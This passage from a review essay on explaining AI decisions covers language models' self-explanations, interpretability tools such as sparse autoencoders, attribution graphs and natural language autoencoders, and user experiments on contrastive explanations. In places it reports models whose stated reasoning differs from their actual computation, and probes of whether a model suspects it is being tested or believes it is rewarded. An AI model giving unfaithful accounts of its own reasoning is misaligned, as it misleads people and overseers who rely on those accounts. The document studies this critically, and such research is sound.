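Both models improved substantially, including on hint tests they had not trained on. Training them to explain their behaviour freely had mixed results. The larger model's accuracy at recognising when a hint had determined its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller one did not improve. On other behaviours, the new explanations helped weak observer models predict what the model would do, but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong. So far, this training works better for teaching models to say whether a change would alter their answer, which anyone with access to the model can test by making the change, than for teaching them to explain why they gave it.

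The studies disagree about whether a model can describe itself better than another model can. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) checked self-reports against models' internal activity and found that a model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model could. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. When a second model learned from the same evidence about the first, it predicted the first model as well as the first predicted itself. If they are right, a model's account of itself is an informed guess that another model could also make.

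### How self-explanations do on the six criteria

An explanation given after the answer meets the criteria of *contrast*, *selection*, *relevance* and *conversation*, because a chatbot can work out the foil, draw on general knowledge of what is unusual or controllable, and ask the person for information it lacks. Reasoning written before the answer does much worse on these four. The model writes it to reach an answer, before anyone has asked why, and it is long. In Young's study, the typical length ranged from 827 to 3,818 *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The reasoning can still be contrastive if the original question names the alternatives.

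Both meet the *causes* criterion only partly, because someone has to change a stated cause and rerun the model to find out whether it affected the answer.

Written reasoning has an advantage in *faithfulness* when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its steps, but someone has to establish that this is so for each model and task. An explanation written after the decision has no comparable tie to it. Testing can show that a stated reason is false, but it doesn't identify the true one, and it can't reveal an influence that nobody thought to test.

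| Criterion | Reasoning written before the answer | Explanation given afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Partly met | Met |
| Selection | Not met | Met |
| Causes | Partly met | Partly met |
| Relevance | Not met | Met |
| Conversation | Not met | Met |
| Faithfulness | Partly met | Not met |

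## Explanations drawn from inside a neural network

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, can add 36 and 59. When researchers asked how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. Inside the network, however, they found that one group of components computed an approximate sum, near 92, while another used the 6 and the 9 to compute the last digit, 5. Combining these results gave 95. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the model's explanation differs from its computation because it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a different process.

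*Mechanistic interpretability* explains a network's behaviour through its internal parts and how they work together, so it doesn't depend on explanations the model generates about itself. But the parts are only numbers, and someone has to work out what they mean.

### Splitting activations into labelled features

As a language model processes each word, every layer produces a long list of numbers called an *activation*. A single number seldom means anything by itself. According to the usual theory, which Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the network represents more concepts than an activation has numbers, so each number helps represent many concepts.

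A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that pulls the overlapping concepts apart:

1. It turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of strengths $f_1, f_2, \ldots$, nearly all of them zero.
2. Each strength $f_i$ belongs to a fixed pattern of numbers $d_i$. The autoencoder multiplies each pattern by its strength and adds up the results to get a copy of the activation, $\hat{h}$.
3. Training makes the copy accurate while keeping few patterns active at once.
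4. A person or a language model reads the passages in which a pattern is most active and writes a label for what they have in common.

In a simple version, training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i, \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

where no strength is negative and λ sets the penalty for using many patterns. Researchers call each pattern a feature. Since that word also means an input such as income, *internal feature* is clearer.

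Unlike the concepts in a concept bottleneck model, a sparse autoencoder's internal features have no names after training, and the training formula doesn't reward patterns people can understand. Researchers label the features afterwards and judge each label by how well it predicts when the feature will be active in new text. Šekrst and Geld point out that a label can pass this test by describing something that often occurs alongside what the feature represents. For example, a feature labelled "missed payments" might respond to any mention of lateness.

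### Tracing an answer about Dallas

Labelled features show what a network represents at some point, but not which of those things led to its answer. An *attribution graph* traces the connections. Lindsey and colleagues built theirs with a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*:

1. They trained a more readable *replacement model*, which substitutes 30 million internal features for the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku.
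2. They ran a prompt through it and added correction terms wherever it differed from the original. Nobody can interpret these terms. They also copied the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without explaining them.
3. They calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.
4. They removed the features and links that contributed little.
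5. They labelled the remaining features and grouped similar ones by hand.
6. They tested the result by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

In one example, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". In the graph, a "Dallas" group activates a "Texas" group, while a "capital" group activates a "say a capital" group. Together, the "Texas" and "say a capital" groups make "Austin" a more likely answer. The researchers then changed these groups one at a time.

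| Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

This is direct evidence about causes, because the researchers changed a supposed cause and the answer changed as the graph predicted. They had also chosen the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results.

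The researchers had to supply the foil, however. They got the "California" features by asking the same question about Oakland, and that comparison explains why the model answered Austin rather than Sacramento. If someone asked why it answered Austin rather than Houston, the explanation would be the "capital" features, since both cities are in Texas. The graph contains both explanations but doesn't determine which one a person needs.

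It also doesn't determine which causes people would pick out. In another example, the model read about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe abdominal pain and high blood pressure, and suggested asking about problems with her vision. Internal features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, led to this suggestion. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about her appetite instead. Pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure. But a midwife, whose patients are all pregnant, would probably cite the blood pressure to explain the suggestion.

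Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The Dallas graph, for instance, also has a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so "because Dallas is in Texas" is a true but incomplete explanation. Some of the other interventions worked only at several times a feature's normal strength, which the researchers take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

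The work is also slow. A trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it.

### Turning activations into sentences

Newer methods train a language model to put activations into words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced models that take activations and a question as input and answer in ordinary language. A user could ask a series of questions, such as what language a text is in or whether the model that produced the activations suspects it is being tested.

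Activation oracles often give unreliable answers. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the answers tend to be vague, and that oracles confidently invent details when pushed to be specific. An oracle can also seem to succeed by paraphrasing the text near the activation. On three tasks where paraphrasing couldn't help, oracles did about as well as guessing. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem, they gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.

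Oracles don't indicate how confident they are either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate their confidence. The best was to list the possible answers in advance and have the oracle score each one. That would suit a question with a few known answers, but someone who asks why a model did something usually can't list every possible reason.

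A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into a few short passages of text. The *reconstructor* sees only this text and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that helps the reconstructor succeed, which researchers measure as

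$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}.$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction, and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

These descriptions can reveal things researchers would not have thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as though the model had identified the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

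### How researchers check the sentences

Recovering the activation is a weak test of whether a description is true. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two claims, that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the activation from the words alone, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without affecting the score.

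*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that supports this objection. Before the main training, an NLA learns to write from Claude's summaries of the text the model was processing. The researchers trained one NLA on normal summaries and another on summaries they had told Claude to make false.

| Summaries used at the start | Variance explained after training | Accurate claims about the text after training |
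|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two scored almost the same, although nearly everything the second one wrote about the text was wrong. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly, and that word matters a lot for recovering the activation. The experiment used a small model and limited training data. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was more accurate. Its accuracy was 64% for claims about a text's theme, 28% for people and things it named, and 24% for specific details.

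Rewarding accuracy directly helps, but it can make the descriptions vaguer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives the example of a text about an event for Korean-language students at Cornell. An ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. An NLA penalised for false claims throughout training described only an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university. Applying the penalty only at the end of training made claims more accurate with little extra vagueness. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead changed what the verbalizer learns from, to account for the whole range of activations that a description could fit. This slowed the growth of invented claims.

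These accuracy checks compare a description with the text the model was processing. They can't show whether a claim about the model's own processing is true, which is what an explanation needs. To test such a claim, researchers can edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 complete a couplet that normally ends in "rabbit". They changed the description to mention a mouse instead, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the couplet then ended in "mouse" or a rhyme for it.

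In a second test, the model's instructions said that it would be rewarded for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's description made the model more likely to give an odd number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the NLA had captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept only that the activation affected the choice. It could equally be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and the same edit would change the behaviour in each case.

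Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the sentences help predict what a model will do. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of another model's unexpected behaviour and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. Access to sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or NLAs did not improve its predictions. The NLA's output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the change did alter the behaviour. The test allowed these tools only to read activations, so it isn't evidence against interventions like the swap of Texas for California.

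Better training may not solve this problem. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, an NLA's descriptions will remain poor at answering contrastive questions, however accurate they become.

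### Explanations for researchers and for everyone else

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that safety requires understanding how a whole system works, and that methods like LIME and counterfactuals can't provide that understanding. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label shows that it mattered, but not why. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond to both pictures and written words, which explains the mistake and makes similar ones predictable.

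In Hilton's terms, this kind of explanation is closer to scientific than to everyday explanation, so dismissing it for not answering a loan applicant's question would be unfair. Kästner and Crook add that laypeople often trust a technology because they believe someone understands it deeply. On this view, an explanation can benefit people who never see it. Kästner and Crook accept that such research is expensive, and want it to complement other methods rather than replace them.

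Their argument justifies the research, but public trust is warranted only if the experts understand the system. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety, so finding no problem would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

NLAs might make these explanations accessible to more people, since reading a paragraph takes less training than reading a graph. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* presents the method to general readers as a way to learn what Claude "thinks but doesn't say", and Neuronpedia (2026) lets anyone try it online. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming important findings by other means, which most laypeople can't do. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might treat a description as testimony, or take the absence of an alarming one as proof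 that nothing is wrong.

For many everyday questions, looking inside the network may also be unnecessary. The lender's chatbot, for example, cited the refused applicant's two years in the job. To test whether that mattered, anyone could change "two years" to "six years" in the file and see whether the chatbot now recommends approval. A researcher could instead replace the internal features for two years with those from the colleague's file, just as Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California, but that would take much longer. The internal test could also show how the chatbot gets from the input to the decision, such as whether it treats a short time in the job as a sign of youth. An auditor looking for age discrimination would need to know that, but it wouldn't help the applicant get a loan.

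### How these explanations do on the six criteria

Attribution graphs meet the criterion of *causes* when researchers test them by intervening in the original model. Sentences generated from activations meet it only partly, because someone has to edit the sentence and observe the effect.

For *contrast*, a researcher has to supply the foil by choosing a second prompt or editing a description. Graphs rank internal features by how much they contributed, so *selection* also requires a record of which features are unusual or controllable. The sentences don't meet the selection criterion because they include what helps to identify an activation, whether or not it affected the answer.

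A researcher can improve an attribution graph's *relevance* by tracing the output that someone asked about, but *conversation* requires a separate system. Activation oracles accept questions and follow-ups, but their answers are often vague, and someone has to turn them into a usable explanation. Both methods need outside checks for *faithfulness*, because a graph describes a replacement model, and an oracle's description can identify an activation correctly but misstate what it does.

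| Criterion | Attribution graphs with interventions | Sentences from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Partly met | Partly met |
| Selection | Partly met | Not met |
| Causes | Met | Partly met |
| Relevance | Partly met | Partly met |
| Conversation | Not met | Partly met |
| Faithfulness | Partly met | Partly met |

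## Experiments on whether people benefit from contrast and selection

The verdicts so far rely on a standard drawn mostly from research on how people explain things to each other. An AI explanation could meet that standard without helping its users. To test whether it helps, researchers must first decide what counts as a benefit, and they have measured at least four kinds.

| Outcome | What it means | Usual measure |
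|---|---|---|
| Liking | People prefer the explanation, or find it clear or trustworthy | Ratings and rankings |
| Understanding | People know how the system reaches its decisions | Predicting its decisions in new cases |
| Correct reliance | People follow good advice and reject bad advice | How often they accept each |
| Learning | People do the task better by themselves afterwards | A test without the AI |

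Three experiments tested contrast or selection directly, and each measured a different mix of these outcomes.

### Learning from a guessed foil

Few systems know what alternative a user has in mind, and asking takes time. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, had a system guess. Their participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, who is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor group activities. The system explained its suggestion in four steps:

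1. A model based on an exercise scientist's choices picks the suggestion, or fact. For Natalie, this is pilates.
2. A second model, trained on laypeople's choices, predicts the wrong answer they are most likely to give. This is the foil, in her case resistance training.
3. The system compares the two exercises on intensity, goals and preferences.
4. GPT-4 writes up the differences and adds basic facts about the exercises.

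For each point of comparison $c$, step 3 calculates

$$\Delta_c = w_c\,\bigl[g_c(\text{fact}) - g_c(\text{foil})\bigr],$$

where $g_c$ is how well an exercise suits the person on that point and $w_c$ is the weight the expert gives it. A positive result is a reason for the suggestion, and a negative one is a point in the foil's favour. If the result is zero, the explanation leaves the point out, as Lipton's Difference Condition requires. The explanation for Natalie therefore grants that resistance training may build more muscle, but adds that pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation also covers the intensity of pilates and the indoor group setting, which don't separate the two exercises.

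The 628 participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with one of five kinds of support, then five more alone. The table shows their scores on the last five questions, adjusted for their scores on the first five. It also shows how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

| Support | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
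| Contrast with a guessed foil | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% | 59% |

People learned more from a contrast with the guessed foil than from an ordinary explanation, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). While using the AI, they were about as accurate with the contrast (56%) as with the ordinary explanation (58%).

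The quality of the guess seems to matter, since a random foil taught people little more than an ordinary explanation did. But the difference between guessed and random foils was only marginally significant. Buçinca and colleagues note that even a random exercise usually met some of the fictional person's needs. They also used one model to guess everyone's answer, although laypeople's choices varied widely. They expect a personalized model to do better.

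Using the participant's own answer guarantees the right foil, but participants learned no more from it than when the foil was guessed. Using their own answer also made them feel less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI. People may dislike being told after every decision why the AI's choice is better.

The contrasts did not protect people from bad advice. On questions where the AI was wrong, participants with AI support answered correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for those without it. One reason may be that the foil in those cases was an even worse choice, so the explanation compared two wrong answers and supported one of them.

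That case was also unfaithful. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. They took its wrong suggestions from the model of laypeople's choices but compared the exercises using the expert's weights, which would have favoured a different exercise. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a contrast can teach people about a task, but provides little evidence about whether it helps them understand an AI system. The researchers also tested people immediately, so the experiment doesn't show how long the gains last.

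### Preferences among six explanations

Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues measured which explanations people prefer. They gave each of 698 participants one of six scenarios, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis, a film recommendation or a driving app's prediction of a late arrival. Participants then ranked six explanations of the AI's decision.

| Explanation | Compares the person with | Reasons given |
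|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nobody | All |
| Counterfactual | Themselves, if their details were different | Few |
| Contrast with others | Someone who got the opposite outcome | Few |
| Contrast with the past | Themselves, when they got the opposite outcome | Few |
| Similar cases, short | Others who got the same outcome | Few |
| Similar cases, full | Others who got the same outcome | All |

Across all scenarios, participants ranked the complete explanation highest for detail, understandability, usefulness, trustworthiness and overall preference. They ranked the counterfactual fifth out of six for detail and understandability. They found it harder to pick out the important information in the complete explanation than in the short ones, but said the complete explanation helped them most to understand the decision.

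The loan scenario was an exception, where the counterfactual and the contrast with others were the most popular. For a late arrival, a contrast with the person's usual journey did about as well as the complete explanation, as did a contrast with a healthier person for a worrying diagnosis. Ahn and colleagues later write that contrastive explanations were less effective in time-sensitive and win-or-lose situations, which is the reverse of these results.

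The written comments help explain why no single type of explanation suited everyone. Some participants disliked any comparison with other people, because "everyone has different personal context". Others liked being compared with people similar to themselves. Many favored plausibility, preferring whichever explanation named a feature they already thought was important. One wrote that "income matters".

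All three contrastive explanations were short and left out some reasons, so their lower ratings could be due to the contrast, the brevity or both. Participants also saw all six explanations side by side, so they could compare the short ones with the complete version and see what was missing. A real applicant would see only one. The researchers also wrote the scenarios and explanations, so participants had no real decision to understand or contest.

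### Greying out irrelevant words

*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested selection by using a task most people already do well, judging whether a film review is positive or negative. An AI also judged each review, and LIME highlighted the ten words that most influenced its judgment. These often included words such as "this" and "movie", which don't show whether the reviewer liked the film.

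To select among LIME's words, the researchers first asked people which words in ten sample reviews mattered. A simple model learned from their answers to predict which words people would consider relevant in other reviews. The system then greyed out the rest of LIME's words, so readers could still see that the AI had used them.

In the first study, 118 people judged 20 reviews. Some saw LIME's original highlighting, and others saw a version based on their own answers about the sample reviews. Those who had given answers found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better, but they also found the work more demanding, and their judgements were no more accurate.

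The second study, with 161 people, used the combined answers of earlier participants, so nobody had to do the extra work. Half the participants judged the same 20 reviews as before, and the others judged a random selection. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews, far more often than usual, to show whether people would notice. These are the results for the random selection:

| | Original highlighting | Irrelevant words greyed out |
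|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Judged the review correctly | 74.6% | 81.8% |

The first row is the average of the other two, because the AI was right exactly half the time. Nearly all the improvement came from people rejecting bad advice, which designers of explanations usually hope for but seldom achieve. The gain would be smaller in ordinary use, because the AI was right 85.2% of the time on its full set of test reviews. If people behaved the same way there, greying out words would raise their accuracy from about 88% to 91%.

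On the 20 fixed reviews, accuracy did not improve and may have fallen slightly. Lai and colleagues found in the first study that most mistakes on this set involved two reviews, and they consider the random selection a better test. That is reasonable, but the positive result then depends on a single comparison between two groups of about 40 people.

The improvement probably came from people's knowledge of which words express an opinion, which the selection added to the explanation, rather than from the explanation being shorter. When the AI was wrong, greying out words raised the share of highlighted words that pointed to the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. This selection also differs from the kind Miller described. The researchers chose words by their relevance to the task, and proposed but did not test versions that would choose abnormal or changeable features.

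### How the three results can fit together

The experiments don't conflict if a good explanation can improve some outcomes without improving others. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, how much people learned was not correlated with how competent they felt. People who felt more connected to the AI, a measure that included trust, were more accurate overall but also followed more of its bad advice. In Lai and colleagues' second study, people felt they understood the AI better even on the fixed reviews, where their decisions did not improve. A ranking like Ahn and colleagues' therefore can't show which explanation would teach people most or help them catch an error.

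None of the three experiments tested whether people understood the AI itself, for example by asking them to predict its next decision. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a systematic review of 229 publications, reports in a preliminary analysis that experiments on explanations cluster around four groups of mental outcomes, one of which is trust and reliance.

The foil may explain another part of the difference. Someone refused a loan almost certainly expected approval, so a writer can supply the right contrast without asking. Someone who gets a film recommendation may have expected any of thousands of films, or nothing in particular. Ahn and colleagues did not ask participants what they had expected, so some of their contrasts may have been with outcomes the participants hadn't expected.

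It also matters whether the person or the AI knows more about the task. Lai and colleagues' participants were good at judging reviews, so an explanation built around what they considered relevant exposed the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues' participants were poor at choosing exercises, and got only about 30% right without help, so the experiment treated their beliefs as mistakes to correct. A system that hid whatever they considered irrelevant might have hidden the facts they needed to learn.

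### Average effects across many experiments

A single experiment's result may depend on its task or its sample. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people had to choose the right answer. Each result is a difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
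|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average person given advice and explanations did better than about 70% of people who had no help, but only about 54% of those given advice alone. Most of the benefit came from the advice.

Even the small remaining effect may be an overestimate. It was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. Haag also compared feature scores, counterfactuals and examples, and found no significant difference between them.

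This is strong evidence that adding a standard explanation to AI advice does little for accuracy. It is weaker evidence about contrast and selection, because the comparison sorted explanations by technique and so grouped counterfactuals together whether or not they used the foil the person had in mind. Haag also left out experiments in which people predicted the model's output or saw explanations only after finishing a task, so the analysis does not cover understanding or much of what people might learn.

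Explanations may also help in ways that accuracy on assisted tasks doesn't capture. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which domain experts could either make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Experts who first received an explanation of the AI's general logic became better at judging their own ability, and then delegated more often and more effectively. The explanation covered the model as a whole, so it could not have contrasted a particular decision with the outcome an expert expected.

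### Whether language models can replace human judges

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to test language models as substitutes. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user and rate explanations from SHAP, LIME, DiCE and two methods that summarise a whole model. It rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities. No method scored highest on all of them. For instance, DiCE scored highest on clarity and usefulness for action, and SHAP on faithfulness.

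To check these ratings, 48 people scored explanations for one task, predicting whether a telephone customer would leave. For the four text explanations, the correlation between the average human and GPT-5.4 ratings was 0.693. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because it pools all eight qualities. If people and the model both tend to rate clarity high and usefulness low, the correlation will be high even if they disagree about which explanation is better.

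GPT-5.4 did disagree with people on usefulness for action, ranking the four explanations in nearly the opposite order (−0.894). Four explanations are too few to establish a pattern, but a refused loan applicant would care about this quality most.

The faithfulness ratings have a different problem, which is that GPT-5.4 saw an explanation and a description of the task but could not run the model to check whether the explanation was true. Its ratings were almost unrelated (−0.127) to a test that removes the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. They were much more closely related to measures of whether an explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend their method for screening explanations before human studies, not for replacing those studies.

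In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five earlier human experiments, including one on learning and one on reliance, and had language models do the participants' tasks instead of rating explanations. They checked whether 14 models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. The average correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

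That average should also be read with caution. Several of the experiments compared only three conditions, and three of the six possible orders give a correlation of at least 0.5, so a model guessing at random would reach that level half the time. Two Claude models that matched the human order for learning and reliance scored −0.5 on an experiment about improving a model's training data.

Kenny and colleagues also explain when a substitute should work. Suppose people's average results with two explanations are $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$, and the language model's results miss these averages by $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$. The model is certain to get the order right if

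$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|.$$

A language model can make large errors and still compare two explanations correctly, as long as its errors are similar for both. But the smaller the real difference between the explanations, the more similar the errors have to be. Buçinca and colleagues found a difference of eight percentage points between a guessed contrast and an ordinary explanation, and most differences in Haag's analysis were small. Language models are therefore least dependable for the comparisons researchers most need to settle. Kenny and colleagues also say their method should not replace tests with users.

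### Whether contrast and selection should be requirements

The evidence doesn't show that people need contrast or selection, because a need would have to hold in nearly every case. A well-chosen contrast helped people learn one task but left them just as likely to accept bad advice. Selection helped people reject bad advice on a task they already knew well, but only for one of two sets of reviews. Many people preferred an explanation with neither property.

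The evidence supports using contrast and selection as starting points for a design, which the designer then tests on the outcome that matters. A hospital that wants its doctors to keep their skills should test them without the AI, and one that wants them to catch the AI's errors should count how many they catch, because satisfaction surveys don't measure either outcome.

The case for contrast is stronger than average for the refused loan, because the foil is easy to guess and the people in Ahn and colleagues' loan scenario favoured explanations that used it. None of these experiments measured whether such an explanation helps anyone get a loan or successfully challenge a refusal.

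Faithfulness needs a justification other than benefit to users, because Buçinca and colleagues' participants benefited from a system whose explanations were sometimes unfaithful. Explanations should be faithful because a person who asks why a lender refused them is asking about that decision, and a false answer misinforms them even if they like it or learn from it.

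## Earlier reviews and the conflicts between the criteria

No method so far meets all six criteria. Current methods may be inadequate, or the criteria may contradict each other, so that no method could meet them all. Earlier reviews help to tell these possibilities apart because they compare methods against similar lists of criteria or describe conflicts between the criteria.

### Reviews based on how people explain things

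Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, checked whether researchers were using what psychologists and philosophers know about explanation. They scanned 22 articles from a workshop's reading list, 17 of which were on topic. An article scored 0 if it cited no research on how people explain things, 1 if it cited some, and 2 if it also built its algorithm on that research. Eleven of the 17 scored 0, four scored 1 and one scored 2. The remaining article cited a work they couldn't find. Only four of the 17 evaluated their explanations with data from people.

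The scan was small, and Miller and colleagues call it illustrative. It also measured what researchers had cited, not what their explanations contained. LIME, for example, scored 0 even though Ribeiro and colleagues had run a series of experiments with people. So the scan doesn't show that the methods failed. But if most designers weren't aiming for contrast or human-like selection, it isn't surprising that their methods need outside help to achieve either.

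Mittelstadt provides a longer list of qualities, divided between the explanation and the act of giving it.

| | Qualities |
|---|---|
| The explanation | Contrastive, selective, short, true and new to the recipient; mentions abnormal causes; matches the model's outputs, including its errors; stays similar for similar cases and similar models |
| The act of explaining | Interactive, relevant to the recipient's question, and at a level the recipient can follow |

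The division reflects a distinction some philosophers draw between correct explanations and good ones. A full list of causes can be correct but still a bad explanation if the recipient can't follow it. Mittelstadt concludes that no "one-size-fits-all" approach can make AI interpretable, because audiences, models and uses differ too much. He does not score methods against the criteria.

### What people have to guess

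*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) compares explanation methods with a list of four things people use to understand behaviour. It starts from evidence that people often make sense of a machine's behaviour as they would a person's, and illustrates the list with the example of a self-driving car that speeds and hits a wall.

| Component | In the example |
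|---|---|
| Internal representation | The software classified a 20 km/h sign as a 50 km/h sign |
| Causes of that representation | Debris covered the camera |
| External causes | A hidden bump threw the car off the road |
| Contrast case | With a clean camera, the car would have driven at 20 km/h |

If an explanation leaves out a component, people may guess it, and a wrong guess will mislead them about what the system will do next. Suppose the explanation is that an image model detected whiskers in a photo of a cat. People will probably assume that it detected the cat's whiskers, but the model may have misidentified blades of grass as whiskers. They would then be surprised when it detects whiskers in a photo of grass alone.

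Jacovi and colleagues found that every kind of method they examined left out at least one component. They didn't count causes outside the model.

| Method | Leaves out |
|---|---|
| Similar training examples | The representation and its causes |
| Training examples that influenced the output | The representation |
| Feature scores, such as LIME and SHAP | The representation, and for text also the contrast case |
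| Concepts detected inside the model | The causes and the contrast case |
| Concepts removed from the model to see the effect | The causes |
| Written reasons from a model trained on human explanations | The causes and the contrast case |

This analysis supports a negative verdict, but by a somewhat different standard. Jacovi and colleagues deliberately assessed only what a recipient would understand, so they had no criterion of faithfulness. They imagined the recipient instead of running a user study, though Xuan and colleagues' interviews later found that people do fill gaps with guesses. They also left out scorecards, searches for counterfactuals and model reconciliation. The written reasons they assessed came from models that justified an answer once, not from chatbots that take follow-up questions.

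Jacovi and colleagues recommend that explanations cover all the components and let people test their guesses by asking about other cases. They treat a wrong guess as a normal step in explaining rather than a failure, as long as the person can discover and correct it.

### Twelve properties and more than 40 goals

The broadest of these reviews, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), examined how researchers tested the explanation methods introduced in 312 papers at major conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only selected examples as evidence. Only 22% included a user study, and about 5% included one with experts in the relevant field.

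The review also proposes twelve properties of a good explanation. Half resemble the criteria used here, some only loosely.

| Criterion | Closest property | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Contrastivity | Tests often check only that explanations of different outputs differ |
| Selection | Compactness | Concerns the length of an explanation, not which causes people would pick |
| Causes | None | The review leaves causality out of its scope |
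| Relevance | Context | Little difference |
| Conversation | Composition and controllability | Separates clear presentation from interaction |
| Faithfulness | Correctness | Little difference |

The other six are completeness, consistency (identical inputs get identical explanations), continuity (similar inputs get similar ones), the simplicity of the features, information about confidence, and coherence with what people already believe.

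The usual test of contrast checks only whether explanations of different outcomes differ, which is much weaker than Lipton's Difference Condition. An explanation of the loan refusal might cite the debt and the missed payment, while an explanation of the colleague's approval cites income and time in the job. These explanations would pass because they differ, but neither shows that four extra years in the job made the difference. The test is still useful because some methods fail it. Adebayo and colleagues found that some heatmaps, which highlight the supposedly important parts of a picture, closely resemble a simple tracing of its outlines. Nauta and colleagues found this test only in papers on heatmaps.

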